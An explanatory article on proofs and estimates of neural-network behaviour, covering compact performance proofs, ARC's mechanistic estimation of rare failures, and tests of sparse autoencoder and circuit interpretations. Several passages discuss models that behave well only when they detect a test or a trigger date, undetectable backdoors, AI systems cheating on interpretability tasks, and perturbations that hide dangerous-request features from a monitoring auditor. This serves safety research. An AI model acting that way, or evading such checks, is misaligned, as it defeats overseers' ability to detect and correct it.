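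The attention scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, one row for each possible last number and one column for each number that could receive attention. If the explanation were exact, all the rows would be the same, because larger numbers would get higher scores whatever the last number was. Singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns and measures the size of each. In these networks, the first pattern, which matches the explanation, has a size of about 7,800, and the next about 13.

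The small patterns look like random noise. Gross told Filan that the networks probably do slightly better without them. If researchers tested the explanation by disabling components, as Quirke and colleagues did with their adders, they would conclude that these patterns don't matter. But a proof has to cover the whole network, including these patterns, so it must allow for the worst values they could have.

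The table is the product of four matrices, and calculating it in full shows that its leftovers are small. That calculation takes too many steps for the shortest proofs, so they have to bound the leftovers in each matrix separately and then allow for the worst way of combining them.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this allowance grows. Each matrix multiplication here adds up 32 products. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 5.7 times the size of one product (the square root of 32), but if all the signs agree, the total is 32 times that size. A worst-case bound must cover the second case, so it is about 5.7 times too large after one multiplication and about 180 times too large after three.

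According to the conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the leftovers in a real network can favour one number over another by at most about 1.8. Treating part of the product separately gives a bound of 5.7, and treating every matrix separately gives 97, or 54 times the true value. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise and consider it a key challenge for the whole approach.

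Filan objected that multiplying four matrices takes little time compared with running a network on every input. Gross agreed and thought it would be feasible even in large models. But most networks have nonlinear units between their matrices, so the matrices can't be multiplied into one, and a proof again has to cover the many combinations of units being on or off.

### A layer that estimates areas

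In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted a proof about a layer of 512 ReLUs. Their networks add modulo 59 and use the method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues had found, which averages the positions of the inputs a and b on a circle. The average lies at half the angle of the sum (or directly opposite), so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had tried every input and confirmed that the MLP does this, but had not explained how.

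Yip and colleagues found that each unit has its own offset φ, and that the offsets are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Apart from scaling, a unit outputs ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), where w is 2π/59 times a whole number. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies this by cos(wc + 2φ) and adds up the results. With infinitely many evenly spread units, the sum would become an integral over all offsets from −π to π:

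∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer. In the real network, each unit supplies one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

This explanation leads to a short proof. The part of the curve that the proof must cover never has a slope steeper than 2, so the error from each rectangle has a simple upper limit set by the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these limits takes one step per unit and covers every a, b and c at once. For the four main frequencies in one network, Yip and colleagues proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. They also tried every input and found that the actual error is 3% to 5%.

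The proved limits are more than ten times too large, mainly because they ignore errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. They are still informative, since a limit above 100% would be compatible with the layer computing nothing of the kind. But they concern only how closely the layer follows the formula, and do not prove that the network gets any particular sum right. (The network does get all 3,481 right.)

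The analysis also explained why the network's scores are hardly worse when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, even though averaging gives little information there. Yip and colleagues found that most units also contain a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, which gives the correct answer extra support in just those cases.

They repeated the analysis on 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies between them. For 295 of these, the true errors were below 10%, while the median proved limit was 40%.

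### Testing rival explanations

Researchers can also use proofs to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks' units sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move a certain object to a certain place. Wu and colleagues later found a structure that accounts for both observations. The weights contain sets of evenly spaced points, and each rearrangement moves the points in a set onto one another, much as turning a cube moves its corners onto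 other corners.

If a network followed this mechanism exactly, the correct answer would have the highest score by the same margin for every pair. The program can therefore build an idealised network from the explanation and run it once to find the margin. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the limit for a pair is smaller than the margin, the real network must get that pair right.

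Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove a bound for each. With the explanation based on classes, the bound was 0% every time. With the new explanation, the bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks work differently. Some, for example, lack units that the mechanism needs for certain pairs of points. The 55 networks without such differences had an average bound of 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the other 45 added almost nothing to it. The failed proofs thus showed that the researchers did not yet understand some of the networks, even though all of them fitted the earlier observations.

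Stander and colleagues supported their explanation with causal tests. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network for which that explanation cannot hold, and the results still supported it. This is a good reason to want stronger evidence than causal tests alone. Causal tests also do not measure how simple an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs partly because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

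A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. As Wu and colleagues point out, the explanation may be correct but incomplete, or the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. No rule determines how to turn an explanation into a proof, so a bound may be poor partly because the researchers didn't think of a better way to do it.

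### Can these proofs reach larger networks?

Each network in these experiments has one layer, and a computer can run it on every input within minutes. When Filan interviewed Gross in March 2025, Gross was advising projects that aimed to go further.

One approach is to fine-tune a network until the noise is small enough for a proof to succeed. The proof would cover only the retrained network, which may be acceptable if that is the one people use. But some of what looks like noise in one part of a network is useful activity from another part, so training cannot simply remove it. Such activity usually does little harm because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Confirming this for a particular network means comparing every pair of directions. Gross suggests rearranging networks so that the directions follow a pattern, which would make their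 overlap easier to bound.

Another project studied small language models using a crosscoder, a separate network that takes in the activity of all the model's layers and learns to reproduce it from a few active "features" at a time. A proof would take the crosscoder as the explanation and bound its errors, including how much each pair of features interacts. This could take less work than running the model on every text if there are far fewer pairs of features than texts. However, Gross expected the bounds to be "almost certainly" vacuous. The plan was to leave out the part of the proof that tracks how errors spread, and use the sizes of the interactions to find where the explanation is incomplete.

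Gross told Filan that, in theory, nothing so far had looked like "a fundamental total obstacle to scaling proofs up". Gross and colleagues are more pessimistic in the 2024 paper, where they speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not help, because there would be no such reason to find. Their slides list compounding errors as an open problem for larger networks, and separately list an exponential dependence on the number of layers. ARC considers proof unworkable for large networks.

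For large, unmodified networks, the results so far favour the pessimists. Combining just four matrices in the worst way made one bound 54 times too large, and a large language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear units between them. Gross's position is easier to defend for networks that developers have retrained or rearranged to suit a proof, but it then depends on whether such networks can perform as well as ordinary ones.

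The method could be useful even if it never produces a guarantee for a large model. Gross wants AI systems to do interpretability research, and they need a goal they cannot reach by cheating. An AI system can label every neuron in a model with a plausible description, and people may have no good way to tell whether the labels are right. If it has to produce a proof instead, people can judge its understanding by the proof's length and the tightness of the bound.

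Gross also favours a compromise in which researchers prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or estimates for the rest. The result would no longer be certain, but researchers would not have to assume that thousands of small, unrelated errors all point in the same direction.

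## Estimating failure rates from the weights

ARC wants to estimate from a network's weights how often something happens, rather than prove bounds, and to accept that the estimate may be wrong. Such an estimate could ignore the worst-case combinations of noise that made Gross and colleagues' bounds so loose. ARC's approach could also estimate the probability of events too rare to turn up in any random test.

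The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A program called a catastrophe detector examines each output of a network and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one random input in a million, and the structure of the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of an alarm is then

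10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who just ran the network and waited for an alarm would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. (Even that gives only a rough figure, because a million runs will include about one case of each condition.)

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If the third always holds when the other two do, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

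Even a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can matter, because it can rise a great deal when the inputs change, as Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation*. ARC therefore uses tiny probabilities to study a network's worst behaviour.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that some algorithm, given a good enough explanation of a network, can estimate the network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling can in about the same time.

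Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, or the detector's verdict on that output (1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise). Averaging M over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of Var[M]/N, where Var[M] is the variance of M(x). ARC writes ε² for 1/N. The estimator G receives the weights, ε and an explanation π, whose length may be at most proportional to the number of weights. It must satisfy

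running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × running time of M

(G − average of M)² ≤ ε² · Var[M]

For example, if M is 1 on 1% of inputs and ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network and may be off by 0.1 percentage points.

These conditions are easy to meet for very rare events. If M is 1 with a small probability p, its variance is about p, so an estimator that always answers 0 meets the error condition whenever p is below about ε². With time for 10,000 runs, it could answer 0 for anything rarer than one in 10,000. ARC hopes for more than the principle guarantees, and expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

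The conditions also have a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer and G could just output it. ARC closes this loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a chess program, c might be the starting position and x the players' random choices. G must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error, averaged over c, must be at most ε² times the average variance. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, so no explanation of reasonable length could list all the answers.

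Someone also has to find the explanation. In a version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm follows the training and builds the explanation along the way. Its running time may be at most proportional to that of the training. If the two take equally long, producing the explanation doubles the total computing time.

Random sampling meets the time and error conditions, at least on average, so the principle would be trivial without the further requirement that G be *mechanistic*. This means roughly that G deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term. Taking it to mean "avoids random samples" is a fair guide, but ARC says this is not entirely correct.

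In ARC's example, a simple argument from a network's weights suggests that its average output should be 0. Suppose an estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. If there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because there is no reason to think the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network really always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short reason for it, which the explanation has to include.

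*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) applies the rule to every part of a network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume they do so in general. The aim is to deal with models that behave well only when they detect a test. A sample of such a model's behaviour would be misleading, and a sample of a component's behaviour could be too. By this standard, the example with three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because its three probabilities come from samples.

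ARC believes the principle because a regularity too large to be chance should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs looks as if it should output TRUE half the time, but the rate estimated from about 10,000 samples is 49%. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but G can try every combination once the explanation identifies the ten inputs. If G only has time for 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than a sampler, which is why ARC claims only that G can match sampling in general.

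### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method is *cumulant propagation*, which it introduced in 2022. A program passes an approximate description of all the inputs through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe several versions. One of the simplest tracks the mean of each unit and the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly two units vary together:

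1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent standard normal numbers, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Apply the layer's weights W. The list of means μ becomes Wμ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLUs. Treat the number entering each ReLU as normally distributed and calculate the mean and variance of what comes out. If the number has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has mean 0.399σ and variance 0.341σ². For two different units, multiply their covariance by the probability that each is on.
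4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then apply the final weights and report the mean of the output.

The numbers entering the first layer of ReLUs really are normally distributed, so the method is exact for a network with one hidden layer. Errors begin with the second. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

Each inner ReLU has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. The method therefore estimates the average of y as 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference is not normally distributed. For instance, the difference is exactly zero whenever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

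In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up hundreds of such terms, and the total is much closer to normal. Cumulants describe the remaining deviation. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants involve three or more units, counting repeats, and are all zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more of them generally improves the estimate if the network is wide enough. In the small example, the leading fourth-order correction lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

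A unit's own variance needs special treatment because the rule for pairs in step 3 would turn a variance of σ² into 0.25σ² instead of the correct 0.341σ². The rule's error shrinks as the network gets wider for two different units, but not for a single unit. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of such terms and a related correction, their estimates no longer improved with width.

With both in place, the squared error falls roughly as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order the program tracks. Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, their best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLUs comes from experiments.

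### Results on random networks

The main experiments, from May 2026, used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights. The best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, they often took longer to run because, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it had made little effort to optimise the code.

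Wu and colleagues also tested cumulant propagation on rare events by estimating how often a number in the final layer exceeds 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. A tester who ran the network that many times without seeing the event could conclude only that its probability is likely below 0.05%. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, which is about a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695. It had a lower error than every rival method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. These errors are averages over many random networks and do not bound the error for any one of them.

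The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, because each layer's approximation adds to the error. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth.

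The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd then ran a public contest to find better methods. The organisers allowed any approach but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling.

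*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's own third-order method over sampling fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, where the method was also unstable. The calculation could still help a sampler. One entrant calculated the average activity at the sixth layer, compared it with the average in the samples, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This made the sampler 2.39 times as efficient on networks not used for tuning. But the leaders of the first phase had published nothing when the survey appeared in August, so it cannot rule out a much better mechanistic method.

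For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A win for such a method in that phase would therefore be weaker evidence about deep networks. All the contest's networks have random weights.

### From random weights to trained ones

ARC's result applies to networks with random weights, which do nothing useful, so their failure rates don't matter in practice. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. This is much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method drops most of them. The estimator would need additional input specifying which ones to keep.

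In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one twice as wide. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network no longer looks random.

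Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already tried estimating the probability of rare outputs from trained language models. According to Hilton, the models were transformers with one to four layers, and the rare event was a particular token, such as "tree", getting the highest score. The inputs were random sequences, with each token chosen independently. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used around a billion runs to find the true probabilities.

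The best method inspired by ARC's ideas records the activity of the last hidden layer in each run and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs would give 10 billion artificial records. The method uses a sorting trick to count how many of these would produce the rare token, which avoids examining them one by one. Like the example with three conditions, it assumes that the parts are independent.

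The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth as much. Two versions of importance sampling did best. The recombination method came next, ahead of ordinary sampling.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, wrote in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* that this was a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. The method is also a limited test of ARC's ideas because it uses only the last hidden layer. When an audience member at Hilton's talk questioned whether the method really used the model's internals, Hilton replied that ARC hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

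Hilton argues for such methods because importance sampling may be unable to find some failures. For example, a model might behave well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. An estimator might instead use the weights to find that three units respond to three different details and that the model misbehaves if all three are on. It could then estimate how often that happens without anyone writing a convincing article.

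Some of the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues designed should stay hidden even from someone who has the complete weights, which limits how well failure rates can be estimated from the weights alone. ARC's conjecture allows for such cases by giving the estimator information about how the weights were trained or otherwise chosen. A customer who receives only the finished network would not have that information.

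### Extrapolating from samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and co-authors also study behaviour too rare to appear in a test, but they do it by extending a trend in samples. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's response will show some unwanted behaviour. This probability may be tiny, but the largest one found tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power of the number of queries.

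Suppose the largest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown a hundredfold. If the trend continues, the largest probability will be about 10⁻² among a million queries and 10⁻¹ among 100 million. A model that looked safe in a small test would then probably misbehave somewhere in widespread use.

Jones and co-authors could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Unlike ARC's methods, this method already works on large trained language models. But it assumes that untested queries continue the pattern of the tested ones, and Winer's rule forbids that kind of assumption. The model whose hidden behaviour begins in 2032 might show no sign of it on any test query, so there would be no trend to extend.

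### The bets behind ARC's programme

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use its estimates. Developers would identify structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. This requires a more robust estimator than measurement alone does, because training a model to lower an estimate favours any weights for which the estimate is wrongly low.

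In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano says success depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. When a simulation of billiard balls or a count of prime numbers gives a surprising result, people have nearly always found a reason eventually, and calculations based on it roughly match the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Nobody can yet calculate from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a given kind of simple maths problem, but Christiano attributes that to the model's size and complexity.

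The other, riskier bet is that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. There is some support for this in the history of mathematics, where people who found interesting phenomena by hand could usually also explain them by hand. It is less clear that the pattern holds for phenomena found by gradient descent, such as those in the larger AlgoZoo networks, which ARC has not yet explained.

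Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its ambitious goals, which would require it to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He estimates that the work could lower the risk of an AI takeover slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and argues that few other projects could reduce it as much. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

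Whether the programme succeeds does not seem really related to whether P = NP, as someone replied to a reader who had called it a bet on P = NP. Verifiers have the hard problem of deciding whether even one counterexample exists, whereas the matching sampling principle requires only the accuracy of sampling, which would almost certainly miss a single counterexample among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why working at ARC made Matolcsi sceptical of its plans. An explanation has a limited size, so the algorithm that builds it must select which parts of a model's behaviour to include. Matolcsi considers this selection crucial for explaining anything interesting and writes that "it seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it". The problem looks especially serious for rare failures. A mechanism that acts on one input in a billion has almost no effect on average performance,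 so an algorithm designed to explain the average is likely to leave it out.

Even with a perfect estimator, someone would have to specify which inputs to consider and what counts as a catastrophe. Winer lists both among the problems that ARC still has to solve. Cumulant propagation starts from a normal distribution, but there is no formula for the messages that people send to a chatbot. To define a catastrophe, a reply on ARC's behalf in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can do so without an investigation revealing it.

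## Interpretations of larger models, tested and bounded

ARC has not fully explained a trained network with 432 parameters, yet researchers regularly publish interpretations of language models with billions. They can do so because they accept a readable approximation of part of the model, checked on a sample of inputs, instead of a full explanation.

### How researchers read a language model

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and the attention and the MLP in every layer add to it. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. Attention is easier to interpret than the hidden units of the MLPs, usually called neurons, because attention weights show which tokens influence which, while one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

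Most researchers deal with this by training a *replacement network*, a more readable network that stands in for part of the model. A *sparse autoencoder* takes the residual stream h and tries to reproduce it through a wide middle layer:

SAE(h) = D·φ(E·h + b) + c ≈ h

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and φ is a ReLU or a similar function that turns weak signals into zero. Training rewards accurate copies and penalises activity in the middle layer, so only a few of its units, called features, respond to any one word. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical test word.

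A *transcoder* has the same form as an autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) because following autoencoder features through an MLP can produce an unmanageably large circuit. A typical autoencoder feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

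Another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. With these labels, researchers can trace how features interact to produce an output, a process Anthropic (2025) calls a circuit. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and some of what the tools show may not reflect the model at all.

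### What the usual checks establish

The simplest check is the reconstruction error, the difference between the replacement network's output and the numbers it should reproduce. Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. These measurements can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well.

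As with the adders, researchers also test a feature's role by switching it off or copying its activity from one prompt to another, then checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. These causal tests cover only a sample of prompts, so an interpretation that holds on 1,000 random prompts could fail on up to 0.3% of similar ones.

Some checks are also too easy to pass. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal tests, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

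### What happens to the features when a sentence changes

Anyone who monitors a model by its features needs those features to stay the same when the wording changes harmlessly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on published replacement networks for five models. They picked an ambiguous word in each sentence and compared the 20 strongest features at that word before and after changing the earlier part of the sentence. In the mildest change they replaced one word with a synonym, in the next they replaced every content word before the ambiguous word, and in the last a language model rewrote the sentence.

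Overlap here is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 features that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in the layer where it was lowest.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
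| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features survive, and 0.05 means that about two do. To get these figures, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on the reworded sentences, recorded the residual stream at the target word, and drew the smallest box containing the results. An attack then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. The box includes points that take some of their numbers from one rewording and the rest from another, and many of these may not correspond to any sentence. Just replacing a word would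 probably cause a smaller change.

The same caution applies to their most striking example, a prompt that asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" have labels related to biology, such as mold growth. The permitted changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". Within the box around such changes, an attack on the four biological features found a point where none of them was in the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features would have let the request through, but nobody has shown that a real sentence reaches that point.

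### Proving how faithful a replacement network is

High overlap is not enough by itself. A replacement network that always activated the same features would score a perfect 1 and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also define faithfulness directly. An autoencoder is *δ-equivalent* to the model on a box if

for all h in the box, every number in SAE(h) is within δ of the same number in h

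For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and the MLP's. The proof method joins the two networks into one that outputs their difference, and a verifier checks whether that difference stays within a bound δ over the whole box. Repeating this with different values of δ gives the smallest bound the verifier can prove. An attack searches for the largest error, and the true worst error lies between the largest one it finds and the smallest proved bound. The process takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

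In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified bound for the autoencoder is typically below 1, and rewording changes the model's residual stream by similar amounts. The gap widens in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still allow meaningful interpretations. Loose bounds are only part of the cause, because the errors that the attacks found also grow. For Llama's autoencoder in layer 1, the median worst error is between 0.055 and 0.225 for one-word changes, and between 0.187 and 1.94 for rewritten sentences.

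They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a loss that includes the size of the set of possible errors, much as certified training does for classifiers. This lowered the certified bound by about 90% and the number of active features from 74 to 14, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences.

The improvement is large, but the guarantee is still weak. The median bound after retraining was about 50, although the median box lets no number move more than 0.69 from its centre. Retraining helped only when the boxes were fairly large. It cut the median bound from 320 to 95 when each number could move by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when each could move by only 0.01.

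The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test.

Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. It changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff also chose words with many meanings, which makes the test harder than ordinary text would. Their results show that a reading of the features can change a great deal within the boxes, but they do not show how much of that change the replacement network causes.

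Each proof covers a single layer. To link the layers into a proof about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that everything one layer can output lies within the box they assumed for the next. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. Even a faithful replacement network might lack a feature for something dangerous, and an auditor would then find no label for it.

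### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit raises the same problem as a feature. To test one, researchers keep its parts, fix the rest of the network at constant values such as zero (a step called patching), and check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the samples with proofs for small image classifiers. They define three guarantees:

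- *Input robustness* means that the circuit's output stays within a stated tolerance of the full network's for every image close to a chosen set of images.
- *Patching robustness* means that the circuit still matches the network on the chosen images when the other parts take any values that some permitted image could give them.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. In the weakest version, removing some one part breaks the circuit. In the strongest, no smaller circuit would do.

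Their program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. It runs the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, and removes the part only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay close. Ordinary circuit discovery follows the same steps but decides what to remove by running samples. The table shows how often the circuits found this way had input robustness.

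| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average parts, ordinary | Average parts, proved | Time, ordinary | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust, as the method ensures. They needed only slightly more parts than the ordinary method's circuits, so the ordinary method had often removed a few parts too many. Results were similar for patching, where circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases.

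These are the strongest guarantees yet for circuits in ordinary image classifiers, but they are limited to networks small enough for α,β-CROWN to handle. Each circuit also covers only the neighbourhood of one batch of images. The proof concerns only whether the circuit reproduces the network's output, not what the circuit's parts mean or whether the output is right.

### Whether there is one correct explanation

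Even a perfect match may not single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example that takes two bits, x and y, and combines six parts by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The parts output

y, x, x, x ⊕ y, x ⊕ y, 0

Everything except the first y cancels, so the network always outputs y. The first part alone is a faithful circuit, and the second and fourth parts together are another, because x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y. These two circuits share no parts, both give the correct output on every input, and neither works if any of its parts is removed.

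Both circuits also lead to wrong predictions about how changes affect the network. Disabling the first part makes the output 0 for every input, though it would have no effect if only the second and fourth parts mattered. Disabling the second part changes the output to x ⊕ y, though it would have no effect if only the first part mattered. Either circuit is good enough for knowing what the network outputs, but someone who wants to repair or retrain the network needs to know about all six parts.

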